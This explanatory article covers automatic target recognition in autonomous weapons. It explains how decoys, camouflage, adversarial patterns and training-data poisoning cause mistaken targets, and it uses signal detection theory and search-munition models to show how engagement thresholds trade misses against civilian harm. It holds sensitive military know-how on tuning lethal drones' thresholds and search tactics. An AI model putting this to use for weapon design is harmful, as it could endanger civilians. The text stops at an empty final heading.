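# Decoys and Mistaken Targets in Autonomous Weapons

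## How a weapon recognises a target, and how it can be deceived

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes, such as "tank" or "air-defence radar". An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator, and it generally needs some form of ATR to do so. Both make mistakes in ordinary conditions, and in war an enemy also tries to cause them. The enemy may use decoys, which are objects or signals made to pass for real targets, or camouflage, which is anything that makes a real target harder to detect or classify. A more recent tool is the adversarial pattern, which is computed to cause errors in a particular kind of recognition model.

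Military decoys are much older than targeting software. In the Second World War, Britain built dummy airfields and towns to draw German bombers away from real ones. In 1944, American aircraft dropped hundreds of dummy paratroopers north of La Ciotat, in France, to pull German troops away from the main landings. Those decoys had to fool people, who could look again or wait for daylight, whereas a weapon on its final approach may have only seconds. The practical question is which human checks still prevent mistaken attacks when an enemy is deceiving the machine and time is short.

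### From sensor to engagement

Whether a drone can recognise an armoured vehicle at the edge of a wood depends first on what its sensor can record. A visible-light camera records shape and colour, and needs light and fairly clear air. An infrared camera records heat. The thermal camera on the American Skydio X10D drone lets operators judge whether a vehicle ran recently or its crew abandoned it, according to the think tank CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and arms makers. Radar sends out radio waves and records the echoes. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path, works at night and in nearly all weather, but its images look little like photographs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target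 Recognition*, warn that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly.

A decoy only has to match what the sensor measures. A plywood tank with the right outline may pass for a tank in a photograph, but an infrared camera will detect no engine heat.

The image then goes through a series of filters. Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, proposed the classical sequence for radar in 1993, and Zhou and colleagues describe its three stages. Pre-screening discards the parts of a large scene that obviously hold no target and passes on candidate regions. Discrimination examines those regions more closely and tries to separate real targets from natural background. Classification assigns what remains to a category, and sometimes to a particular model. More recent work tends to group the first two stages as "detection". CSIS describes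 a similar process of detection and classification for drones in Ukraine, followed by tracking, since the target vehicle may drive off.

At each step the software computes a score and declares a target if the score is above a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.70 and the vehicle by the wood scores 0.83 for "tank", the software declares a tank. It would do the same for a tractor with a long trailer that scored 0.74. The score measures how closely an object resembles what the model has learned to associate with tanks. It may not equal the probability that the object is a tank, and it does not indicate whether attacking the object would be lawful. A higher threshold reduces false detections but causes the software to miss more real targets.

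Radar pre-screening usually adjusts the detection threshold to the background. A constant false alarm rate detector slides a window across the image, estimates the clutter around each point and sets a local threshold intended to keep the false alarm rate fixed. Clutter is everything in a scene that is neither a target nor a decoy, including trees, rocks, civilians and their cars. The method depends heavily on the window's size. A large window takes in several kinds of ground, which makes the clutter estimate inaccurate, while a small one holds too few samples, which makes the threshold erratic. Zhou and colleagues report that no single statistical model can handle the abrupt changes at the edge of a city, in a crowded harbour or across mountains. Cities and harbours are full of civilians, so the false alarm rate is probably hardest to keep fixed where a false alarm could do the most harm.

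Engagement comes last. The software either shows the declared target to an operator or steers the weapon towards it.

Older systems recognised targets by template matching, which compares sensor data with stored examples. In the 1980s, the American Tomahawk cruise missile used a related technique to work out its own position, matching images of the ground below against stored ones, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"). Later, engineers chose distinguishing features by hand, such as the pattern of a vehicle's strongest radar reflections, and a fairly simple program sorted objects by them. A trained classifier, today usually a neural network, learns its own features from a large set of labelled images.

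This saves the engineers a lot of work, and it usually recognises more. But nobody chose the features, and often nobody can identify them. Zhou and colleagues note that such models may rely on correlations that hold within one dataset and fail outside it, and that accuracy often drops when the radar's angle or the vehicle's configuration changes. For example, if most of the tanks in the training images stand on churned mud, the model may treat mud as evidence of a tank. An object unlike anything in the training data is called out-of-distribution, and an ordinary classifier will still give it a score.

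Whether trained classifiers cope well with deception is less clear than their makers suggest. A CSIS report lists among its findings that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage, but it also calls them one of the most pressing challenges for automatic target recognition and says they confound both algorithms and operators. Both can be true if engineers keep retraining the models on fresh battlefield images, which CSIS says they do in Ukraine. But retraining takes time. The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and missiles by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type, and during that week the new type falls outside the model's training distribution.

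### What people decide, and when

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses the US military's three categories of weapon, which are based on what the operator does. Much of the public debate uses the same labels.

With a "human in the loop", a person approves each attack. The weapon is semi-autonomous, so once activated, it is meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. According to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, Ukrainian military officials maintain that people still make the decisions on lethal force, though developers warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer.

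With a "human on the loop", the weapon proceeds unless a person vetoes the attack. *Human Machine Interfaces* (2022), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes the interface operators need to monitor a system and, if necessary, deactivate or override it. A veto only helps if the operator notices the mistake in time. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, argues that under realistic conditions such supervision becomes rubber-stamping, because the machine works faster than people think and because people tend to accept its output. Experiments with operators can test this claim.

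Weapons with a "human out of the loop", which need no human action after activation, have existed for decades in narrow roles. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, lists systems that can engage without operator input, including Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area and attacks radars. CSIS, describing practice up to 2024, wrote that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine, but reports from 2026 show that this is now out of date. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist story in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to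 around mid-2024 but adds the caveat "if confirmed". The test was a one-off, and the manufacturer that confirmed it has a commercial interest in the claim.

Even in such cases, people have decided a good deal beforehand. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone chose and struck its own target using a map that people had drawn. UNIDIR therefore counts limits on the weapon's parameters and on the environment of use as forms of control, alongside an operator's actions during the attack. A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests abandoning talk of loops for autonomous weapons because it falsely implies that somebody is watching all the time.

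The most common borderline case is terminal guidance, which Ukrainian forces call last-mile navigation. A person picks the target and the machine follows it. In the version that CSIS saw from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a truck in the video feed and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the onboard software takes over the flying. One algorithm tracks the truck, another handles the flight, and a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. This helps because portable jammers cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, and even a working link may lag by two or three seconds. CSIS's interviewees put the success rate at around 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation, against 10 to 20 percent without it.

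With terminal guidance, a person recognises the target before lock-on, so if a dummy fools that person, the drone will follow the dummy. Terminal guidance can remove the second look, a further observation by a machine or person before the attack. Some Ukrainian systems lock on from a kilometre away. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover that distance, long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, the pilot can still make small corrections during the approach if the link holds. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot's last look at the target was before lock-on.

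Some weapons must also find the target again themselves. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot detects an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and picks up the aircraft there. Whether a human is in the loop depends on whether the loop ends at launch or at impact. The Congressional Research Service classes such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous. For the study of mistakes, it matters more that the missile must recognise the target itself after a human has last looked at it, and that an enemy can interfere with this step.

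Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, says that forces had until now used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. A Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 apparently used a drone that selects the final target itself. By this account, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and on the approach the drone selects a target there, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded close by, killing three civilians.

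The evidence for the drone's autonomy is circumstantial but fairly strong. Investigators found no control antennas on drones from these attacks, and none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting. They also found a small Nvidia computer. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, says this model is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. Ukrainian experts say the computer's code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. But all of this comes from the Ukrainian side, and the wreckage reporters photographed belonged to other drones.

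### Four effects of deception

The same net can hide a tank or, when draped over an empty wooden frame, make it look as if a tank is hidden there. Sorting deception by its effect on the weapon is therefore more useful than sorting it by material.

Deception can hide real targets or present false ones. CSIS reports that Ukraine's defence ministry tests its recognition models on images of tanks in bushes or under anti-drone nets, because a model that does well on tanks in the open may miss these. Both sides in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks as false targets. Designers can compute an adversarial pattern to produce either effect.

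Saturation overwhelms a defence with many objects at once. An intercontinental missile, for example, may release decoys along with its warhead. The defender's software might be able to tell them apart perfectly well given a minute for each, but it doesn't have that long, and there may not be enough interceptors for every object. Saturation also uses up the time in which a person could have checked the targets again.

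The last kind of deception corrupts training data long before the attack. CSIS notes that Ukrainian companies train models partly on open-source material, including social media. If photographs of dummy rocket launchers circulate there as photographs of real ones, a model may learn to identify the dummies as launchers. ARI lists this kind of "data poisoning" among the ways to turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy into a vulnerability. This is an argument about what an enemy could do, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for nets and inflatable tanks.

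### Two errors, and what a false alarm can cost

All these tricks push the system towards one of two errors. A false alarm occurs when the system declares a target where there is none. A miss occurs when it fails to declare a real target. Zhou and colleagues give the usual formula for the false-alarm rate:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

Here $FP$ is the number of non-targets the system wrongly declares to be targets, and $TN$ is the number it correctly rejects.

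A hypothetical weapon passes over 100 objects, 10 of which are tanks. It declares 12 targets: nine tanks, two dummies and a bus. It has missed one tank in ten, and its false-alarm rate is about 3.3 percent, because it wrongly declared 3 of the 90 other objects to be targets. The rate would be the same if the two dummies had also been buses, because the formula doesn't distinguish between kinds of non-target.

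A false alarm can mean attacking a decoy, which wastes a munition as the enemy intended, or attacking a bus, which kills the people in it. Attacking a friendly vehicle also counts as a false alarm. A force with plenty of cheap drones may accept wasting many of them on decoys and set a threshold that allows a high false-alarm rate, but the same threshold then applies to buses. Better recognition of decoys does not necessarily protect civilians either. Retraining a model on images of inflatable tanks teaches it how they differ from real tanks, but may teach it nothing about buses. A single false-alarm rate, without a breakdown by type of object, does not show how dangerous the weapon is to civilians.

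Civilians can also die when the software identifies an object correctly. If the accounts from Zaporizhzhia are right, the drone's software had learned to recognise propane tanks, which are likely to be found at petrol stations. Had the drone reached a propane tank, the statistics would have counted a correct detection. Error rates measure how accurately the software assigns objects to the classes on the weapon's list, but people choose those classes. According to CSIS, one Ukrainian targeting module can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. A weapon can use the ability to recognise a minivan either to avoid it or to hit it, and adjusting the threshold does not determine which.

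## How deception changes the balance of false alarms and misses

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematics for yes-or-no decisions based on unreliable evidence. Statisticians and psychologists arrived at its modern form at about the same time, in the early 1950s (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*), and medical researchers now use it to judge diagnostic tests. It separates how well a system can tell targets from other objects from the threshold, which is how much evidence the system requires before it declares a target. A simple error rate mixes the two. Decoys and camouflage make targets harder to distinguish from other objects. The attacking force can respond at once by moving the threshold, and the danger to civilians depends largely on whether it raises or lowers it.

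Missile defence engineers have already applied this mathematics to decoys. *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Weiner and Rocklin, 1994) describes work that began in 1976 on how well a defence must distinguish warheads from decoys. Much of the reasoning also applies to a drone looking for tanks.

### One look, with no deception

Suppose an ATR system looks once at each of 1,020 objects and gives it a score. Twenty are tanks and 1,000 are clutter, such as boulders, barns and buses. The scores for each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for clutter and 3 for tanks. (The scale is arbitrary, so a score can be negative.) The curves overlap because some tanks are muddy or half hidden, and some barns look like tanks from certain angles.

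The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is the separation, or $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{clutter}}}{\sigma} = \frac{3 - 0}{1} = 3$$

Weiner and Rocklin use the same quantity and call it the k factor. At zero, the system is guessing.

A threshold of 2 is one standard deviation below the average tank's score, so about 84 percent of tanks score above it and the system misses the other 16 percent. It is also two standard deviations above the average score for clutter, so about 2.3 percent of the clutter scores above it. On average, the system declares 17 tanks and 23 pieces of clutter to be targets.

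With a threshold of 1, the hit rate rises to 98 percent and the false-alarm rate to 16 percent. With a threshold of 3, they fall to 50 percent and 0.13 percent. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve, and Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) write in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that a decision-maker facing overlapping signals cannot reduce misses without increasing false alarms. Reducing both requires a larger $d'$, which might come from a better sensor, a better model or a closer view.

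The share of correct answers is a poor guide to how well a system distinguishes targets from other objects, or to its balance of false alarms and misses. Wixted compares two people taking a memory test. One has a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent, and the other has rates of 98 and 50 percent. The first gets 84 percent of the answers right and the second only 74 percent, yet both have a $d'$ of 2. The second person is more willing to say yes. The problem is worse in the tank example. At a threshold of 2, the system classifies 97.5 percent of the objects correctly, but a system that never declared a target would classify 98 percent correctly.

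### Why a low false-alarm rate can still mean mostly wrong targets

Precision is the share of declared targets that are real. It depends on the hit rate $H$, the false-alarm rate $F$ and the numbers of targets and non-targets, $N_T$ and $N_C$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{N_T H}{N_T H + N_C F} = \frac{20 \times 0.841}{20 \times 0.841 + 1000 \times 0.0228} \approx 0.43$$

So more than half of the declared targets are not tanks, even though the system wrongly declares only one piece of clutter in 44, because there is much more clutter than there are tanks. With 1,000 tanks among the 1,000 pieces of clutter, the same system at the same threshold would have a precision of 0.97, and with two tanks left, 0.07. Precision therefore falls as a force destroys its targets or the enemy withdraws them, even if the software stays the same.

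The ROC curve doesn't show this, because neither of its axes depends on how common targets are. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example from work on biological data. A classifier has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 40 percent. On ten positive and ten negative cases, its precision is 0.6. On five positive and fifteen negative cases, its precision falls to 0.33, although the hit rate, false-alarm rate and overall accuracy are unchanged.

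The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. In the tank example, it is 0.98. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure even if the weapon picks the wrong object more often than the right one.

### What a threshold implies about costs

Which threshold is best depends on what the errors cost. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard rule. A decision-maker should declare a target when the evidence favours "target" by at least the factor

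$$\beta = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \times \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{miss}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of objects that are targets. $C_{FA}$ is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly leaving the object alone, and $C_{miss}$ is how much worse a miss is than a hit. The "evidence" is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times likelier a given score is for a tank than for a piece of clutter. With the two bell curves of the example, the rule gives a best threshold of

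$$t^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the best threshold is 2.8. The system then finds about 12 tanks and mistakes two or three pieces of clutter for tanks. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the best threshold is 3.6. The system then finds only about six tanks, but it mistakes a piece of clutter for a tank only once in every five or six searches.

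The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a given threshold to be best. A threshold of 2 is best only if missing a tank is about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. A force that sets the threshold at 2 is acting as if it had chosen that ratio, though perhaps nobody in the force ever did.

Lynn and colleagues show that when the harm from a false alarm varies, the best threshold for the average harm is not the average of the best thresholds. Suppose half of the clutter is boulders, and attacking one is a tenth as bad as a miss. The other half is occupied vehicles, and attacking one is ten times as bad as a miss. The best threshold would be 2.0 for the boulders alone and 3.6 for the vehicles alone, which average 2.8. But the best single threshold for the mixture is 3.3, because attacking a vehicle is so much worse than attacking a boulder.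 A force that tunes its weapon on a test range full of boulders will probably set the threshold too low for a road with occupied vehicles on it.

### Adding decoys

The enemy now puts out 40 decoys. They are good but imperfect, with a mean score of 2.5 and the same standard deviation as everything else. At a threshold of 2, about 69 percent of them pass as tanks, which adds 28 false alarms and lowers precision from 0.43 to 0.25.

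The force still finds 17 tanks and wrongly declares 23 pieces of clutter. As long as the threshold doesn't change, the decoys in this model waste munitions but don't endanger any more buses. They also barely change the usual test statistic, the area under the ROC curve, which falls only from 0.98 to 0.97.

Raising the threshold to 3 restores precision to about 0.42, but misses rise to 50 percent. The enemy saves about seven more tanks without hiding any of them. The higher threshold also makes civilians safer, because false alarms from clutter drop from 23 to about one.

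A force has little reason to raise the threshold that far if it still regards a miss as 11 times as bad as a false alarm and counts an attack on a decoy as an ordinary false alarm. Its best threshold then rises only from 2 to about 2.1. The separation between decoys and tanks is just 0.5, so a higher threshold discards tanks almost as fast as it discards decoys. A force with few munitions, or one that has promised its commanders a certain precision, has more reason to raise the threshold.

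Weiner and Rocklin explain why decoys are harder to deal with than ordinary noise. Engineers understand the statistics of radar noise well enough to push the false-alarm probability below one in a hundred million by raising the threshold. They cannot do this with decoys, because the link between an object's physical properties and what the sensor records is less well understood and less repeatable. A better sensor reduces measurement error, which narrows the spread of readings from warheads and from decoys. But warheads and decoys also vary among themselves, so readings from good decoys can overlap with those from warheads even when the sensor is perfect.

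In the extreme case the separation is zero, and no threshold helps distinguish decoys from real targets. Wilkening (2000), in *A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness*, describes an attack by its number of warheads and its number of such "undiscriminated decoys".

### Hiding the targets

If there are no decoys and the 20 tanks are under nets, the nets lower the tanks' mean score from 3 to 2. With the threshold still at 2, the system misses half of the tanks. It still mistakes 23 pieces of clutter for tanks, so precision is about 0.31.

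To keep its old hit rate of 84 percent, the force has to lower the threshold to 1. About 159 pieces of clutter then score high enough to be declared targets, and precision falls to about 0.10.

| Situation | Threshold | Tanks missed | Clutter declared | Decoys declared | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 2 | 16% | 23 | – | 0.43 |
| 40 decoys | 2 | 16% | 23 | 28 | 0.25 |
| 40 decoys | 3 | 50% | 1 | 12 | 0.42 |
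| Camouflaged tanks | 2 | 50% | 23 | – | 0.31 |
| Camouflaged tanks | 1 | 16% | 159 | – | 0.10 |

Hiding targets can therefore endanger civilians who are nowhere near the nets, if the attacker lowers the threshold to keep finding as many tanks as before. The nets do not change the clutter scores, so all of the additional danger comes from the attacker's decision to lower the threshold.

That decision implies a change in values, though it may seem only to maintain the weapon's performance. A threshold of 2 was right against tanks in the open for a force that regarded a miss as 11 times as bad as a false alarm, but a threshold of 1 is right against camouflaged tanks only if a miss is 50 times as bad. A force that kept its original ratio would lower the threshold only to 1.75. It would then miss 40 percent of the tanks and mistake about 40 pieces of clutter for tanks. That is worse for civilians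 than the 23 false alarms at a threshold of 2, but far better than the 159 at a threshold of 1.

A more careful force might even raise its threshold. If it regards a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, the best threshold rises from 2.8 to almost 3.0 once the tanks are under nets. Lynn and Barrett explain that the harder it is to tell two things apart, the more a decision-maker should lean towards the choice that already looks better given the base rates and the harm from each kind of error. Where targets are rare and false alarms are terrible, that means leaving more objects alone. Requiring a fixed hit rate is dangerous because, once the enemy camouflages its tanks, the force can maintain that rate only by accepting more false alarms, which harm other people.

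Disguise can concentrate the risk on particular civilians. Weiner and Rocklin distinguish "simulation", which makes decoys look like warheads, from "antisimulation", which makes warheads look like decoys. An army could use antisimulation on land by disguising a rocket launcher as a lorry. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pieces of clutter are real lorries, and that they look a bit like military vehicles, with a mean score of 1. The system declares about 16 of them to be targets at a threshold of 2, and 50 at a threshold of 1.

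### Why a score stops working as a probability

Engineers can convert scores into probabilities if they know how often objects with each score are real targets. In the example without deception, an object that scores exactly 2.5 has a 29 percent chance of being a tank. This chance depends on the mix of objects in the scene, so it can change even when the object, its image and its score stay the same. It falls to 17 percent with the 40 decoys in place and to less than 4 percent with 400.

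Ordinary changes of scene cause the same problem. A model calibrated in a desert will be miscalibrated in a suburb, but engineers can correct for this by collecting new data. Deception is worse because the enemy chooses the mix of decoys and real targets, can change it overnight, and has reason to keep it secret. If a screen shows an operator "87 percent tank", that figure is at best the share of similar images that were tanks in some earlier collection.

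*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (2022) makes a similar distinction for a detector whose incoming messages an opponent may alter. The detector is designed to find as much as possible while keeping its estimated false-alarm rate below a fixed limit. It computes that estimate from the messages it receives, so the actual rates can differ. The opponent in the paper gains from misses but not from false alarms. This reasonably describes an army hiding its tanks, but not one putting out inflatable tanks to cause false alarms.

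### The threshold as a move in a game

If the enemy can respond to the threshold, the cost formula no longer determines which threshold is best. Suppose the enemy learns that the threshold is 2. Its crews add netting until their tanks score just below 2 and then stop, because heavy netting makes it harder to move and fire. The force lowers the threshold to 1.8, and the crews add another layer. Eventually the force gets too many false alarms, so it raises the threshold again, and the crews take some of the netting off.

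*Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) describes the same trade-off for software that detects intruders in a computer network. A low threshold forces intruders to weaken their attacks to stay hidden, but it produces many false alarms. A high threshold reduces false alarms but allows bolder attacks. By analogy, a low threshold on a weapon may have some military value even when the weapon hits nothing, since a tank that has to stay under its camouflage net can do little fighting. But the extra false alarms may harm civilians.

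Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, find the equilibrium of such a contest, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In their model, an attacker such as a spammer gains a reward from each attack and incurs a penalty if the filter catches it. The defender loses what the attacker gains and is also penalised for false alarms. Ordinary users behave at random and take no part in the game. At equilibrium, the defender has to choose at random among several thresholds, because the attacker could exploit any fixed one. The attacker mostly imitates ordinary users, within the range of behaviour that benefits it most.

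Both results are troubling when applied to weapons. With random thresholds, a force would attack a certain kind of bus on some days and spare it on others, which a commander would find hard to justify to an inquiry. And if the best disguise is to resemble ordinary users, an army hiding its vehicles always has an incentive to make them look civilian. In this model, civilians affect the defender's choice only through the weight it gives to false alarms. If a force sets that weight low, its optimal strategy will be terrible for civilians.

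An enemy can also use decoys and camouflage together. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) analyses an opponent who alters both harmless objects and real targets, within a fixed limit on how much each may change. The defender considers only decision rules that keep false alarms below a set level under the opponent's worst possible alteration, and then tries to minimise misses.

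This kind of caution causes many misses. If the force in the tank example wanted no more than 5 percent of the decoys to pass, it would need a threshold of about 4.1 and would miss 87 percent of the uncamouflaged tanks. If the decoys were perfect, it would miss 95 percent of those tanks.

Tondi and colleagues also prove that, for very long sequences of measurements, the opponent has one way of altering them that is best whatever the defender does. If something similar held for weapons, keeping the threshold secret would give little protection. They also find that if the opponent can alter objects enough, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss cannot both shrink exponentially as measurements accumulate, which matters for any plan that relies on repeated looks. But the proofs assume that successive measurements are statistically independent before the opponent alters them, and that the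 defender uses only how often each value occurs. Images of vehicles do not fit this description, so the results suggest a risk but do not predict how a weapon would perform.

### Where the simple model fails

Using two equal bell curves simplifies the arithmetic, but Wixted notes that measured ROC curves often depart from the equal-variance assumption. The tails matter most, because with 1,000 pieces of clutter even a slightly fatter tail contains many objects. If the standard deviation of the clutter were 1.25 instead of 1, a threshold of 2 would produce 55 clutter false alarms instead of 23. Precision would be about 0.23, slightly worse than with the 40 decoys. At a threshold of 3, clutter false alarms would be about six times as common as in the equal-variance model. A force that relies on a high threshold to protect civilians depends on the part of the curve for which it has the least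 data.

Raising the threshold can also lower precision. The decoys in the example score a little lower than tanks, but an enemy could build decoys that score higher than most tanks. Suppose the 40 decoys have a mean score of 4. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 then lowers precision from 0.22 to 0.14, because it removes a larger share of the tanks than of the decoys. Weiner and Rocklin show that a single threshold can still be optimal with several kinds of decoy if the system first converts its measurements into the relative likelihood of "warhead" and "decoy". A very high raw score might then be evidence that an object is a decoy. But the conversion requires knowing what the decoys look like to the sensor.

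The force usually doesn't know how many decoys there are and can't work it out by counting declarations. At a threshold of 2, the system declares about 40 objects without decoys and about 67 with the 40 decoys. The additional 27 or so could also come from 33 newly arrived tanks, and a commander who expects an offensive may well interpret them that way.

Retraining changes the score curves. If engineers collect images of the decoys and the new model lowers their mean score from 2.5 to 1, only about six decoys pass at a threshold of 2, and precision recovers to 0.37, though the enemy can repaint the decoys in the meantime. Retraining may also lower the scores of real tanks that resemble the decoys. If the mean for tanks falls from 3 to 2.7, misses rise from 16 to 24 percent. Lowering the threshold to detect those tanks puts more clutter at risk, just as it would if the enemy had used nets.

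All of these calculations also depend on knowing the distributions. Silberman (1998), in *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, explains that engineers would normally set a threshold in advance from the error probabilities they want, and that those probabilities come from modelled distributions for each class of object. Field test measurements are believable, but the test radars have the best viewing positions and are more sensitive than the radar used in combat. Simulations can cover many more conditions but may leave out real-world effects. Military trials provide some measured error rates to compare with the theory.

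Some systems don't use a threshold. Silberman describes a defence that must find the one warhead in a cloud of debris, so it selects whichever object looks most like a warhead. A drone with a single explosive charge could work the same way. But the highest score among 1,000 pieces of clutter will typically be about 3.2, which is higher than the average tank's score. Without a minimum score, such a drone would attack something even if no tanks were there.

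## What models of a searching weapon predict

In the tank example, the software scored every object in the scene before anyone counted the errors. A drone with a single warhead instead flies over objects one at a time and attacks the first one it declares to be a target, which ends the search. A false alarm early in the flight therefore wastes both the munition and the chance to find the real target later.

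Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology modelled this problem for "wide area search munitions", small flying weapons that look for vehicles on their own. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) traces the theory to a 1998 paper by David Jacques and Robert Leblanc. They objected that munitions were usually rated by their chance of killing a target with one shot, which ignores the difficulty of searching tens of square kilometres to find a target.

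### One target and one warhead

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, starts with a weapon that sweeps a search area once. The area contains one real target, equally likely to be anywhere in it, and randomly scattered false targets, which are decoys or clutter that the software might declare to be targets. Let $n$ be the average number of false declarations the weapon would make over the whole sweep if it kept flying instead of attacking, and let $P$ be its chance of recognising the real target when flying over it.

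Suppose the target lies a fraction $x$ of the way through the sweep. The weapon reaches it only if it has made no false declaration so far. On average it would have made $nx$ of them, and for randomly scattered objects the chance of none is $e^{-nx}$. Averaging over all possible positions gives

$$P_{\text{target}} = P\int_0^1 e^{-nx}\,dx = P\,\frac{1-e^{-n}}{n}$$

The weapon attacks nothing if it makes no false declaration and also misses the target, which has probability $(1-P)e^{-n}$. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, obtain the chance of attacking a false target from what remains:

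$$P_{\text{false}} = 1 - P_{\text{target}} - (1-P)e^{-n}$$

With $P = 0.84$, the hit rate from the tank example at a threshold of 2, the results are:

| False declarations expected ($n$) | Attacks the target | Attacks a false target | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

The weapon recognises the target equally well in all three rows. It just gets there less often.

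A few decoys are enough to move it from the second row to the third. Each decoy in the tank example had a 69 percent chance of passing as a tank, so three of them add about 2 to $n$.

With $n$ at 0.5 and no decoys, each drone has a 0.24 chance of a false attack, which always falls on clutter, such as a passing bus. Decoys draw four-fifths of the false attacks and reduce the chance that a drone hits clutter to about 0.14, so each drone is less dangerous to civilians. But a force that wants to attack as many real targets as before has to send slightly more than twice as many drones, and together they hit clutter about 20 percent more often than the original number did.

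### Thresholds and search areas

A weapon with a lower threshold always finds more targets in a single look, but it can find fewer in a search. Kish and colleagues work through a case with an average of 25 false targets in the area. With the best constant threshold, the weapon recognises only 72 percent of the targets it meets, and it has a 0.54 chance of attacking the target and a 0.32 chance of attacking something else. By their formulas, a threshold low enough to recognise 95 percent would cut the chance of attacking the target to 0.23, because the weapon would usually attack a false target first.

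In this example, if the planner caps the chance of a false attack at 0.20, the chance of attacking the target falls only from 0.54 to 0.48.

The threshold can also change during the flight. Without a cap, the best schedule lowers it steadily until, near the end, the weapon attacks whatever it meets. Kish and colleagues call this a "go for broke" tactic, and it is optimal because an unused warhead is worth nothing in their model. Changing the threshold improves success by at most 3.4 percent in this case, which seems a very small gain in return for a weapon that attacks indiscriminately in its last minutes.

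Limiting the search area can do more to prevent false attacks. In their third case, the target is near a reported position, with some location error, and the weapon spirals outwards. If it searches out to ten standard deviations of that error, it has a 0.61 chance of attacking the target and a 0.39 chance of attacking a false one. Stopping at two standard deviations, with the same threshold, would lower these chances to 0.57 and 0.25, because the outer part of the search adds mostly false attacks.

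Kress, Baggesen and Gofer (2006), in *Probability Modeling of Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles (UCAVs)*, ask whether designers should improve recognition of targets or rejection of other objects. They model eight single-shot drones over twelve objects, eight of them valuable. The drones recognise 70 percent of valuable targets and reject 80 percent of the rest, and on average they destroy 54 percent of the valuable ones. Improving recognition by a fifth, to 84 percent, raises the share destroyed to 56 percent, while improving rejection by a fifth, to 96 percent, raises it to 64 percent.

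That comparison favors rejection, because raising rejection from 80 to 96 percent removes four-fifths of its errors, while raising recognition from 70 to 84 percent removes fewer than half. But rejection still matters more in a fairer test, where each rate rises from 50 to 100 percent. The increase in recognition improves the result by 18 percent, and the increase in rejection improves it by around 50 percent. A drone that fails to recognize a target may find it again later, but it can't take back an attack. The model does understate how much missed targets matter, because its drones never run out of fuel.

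### What a second look buys and costs

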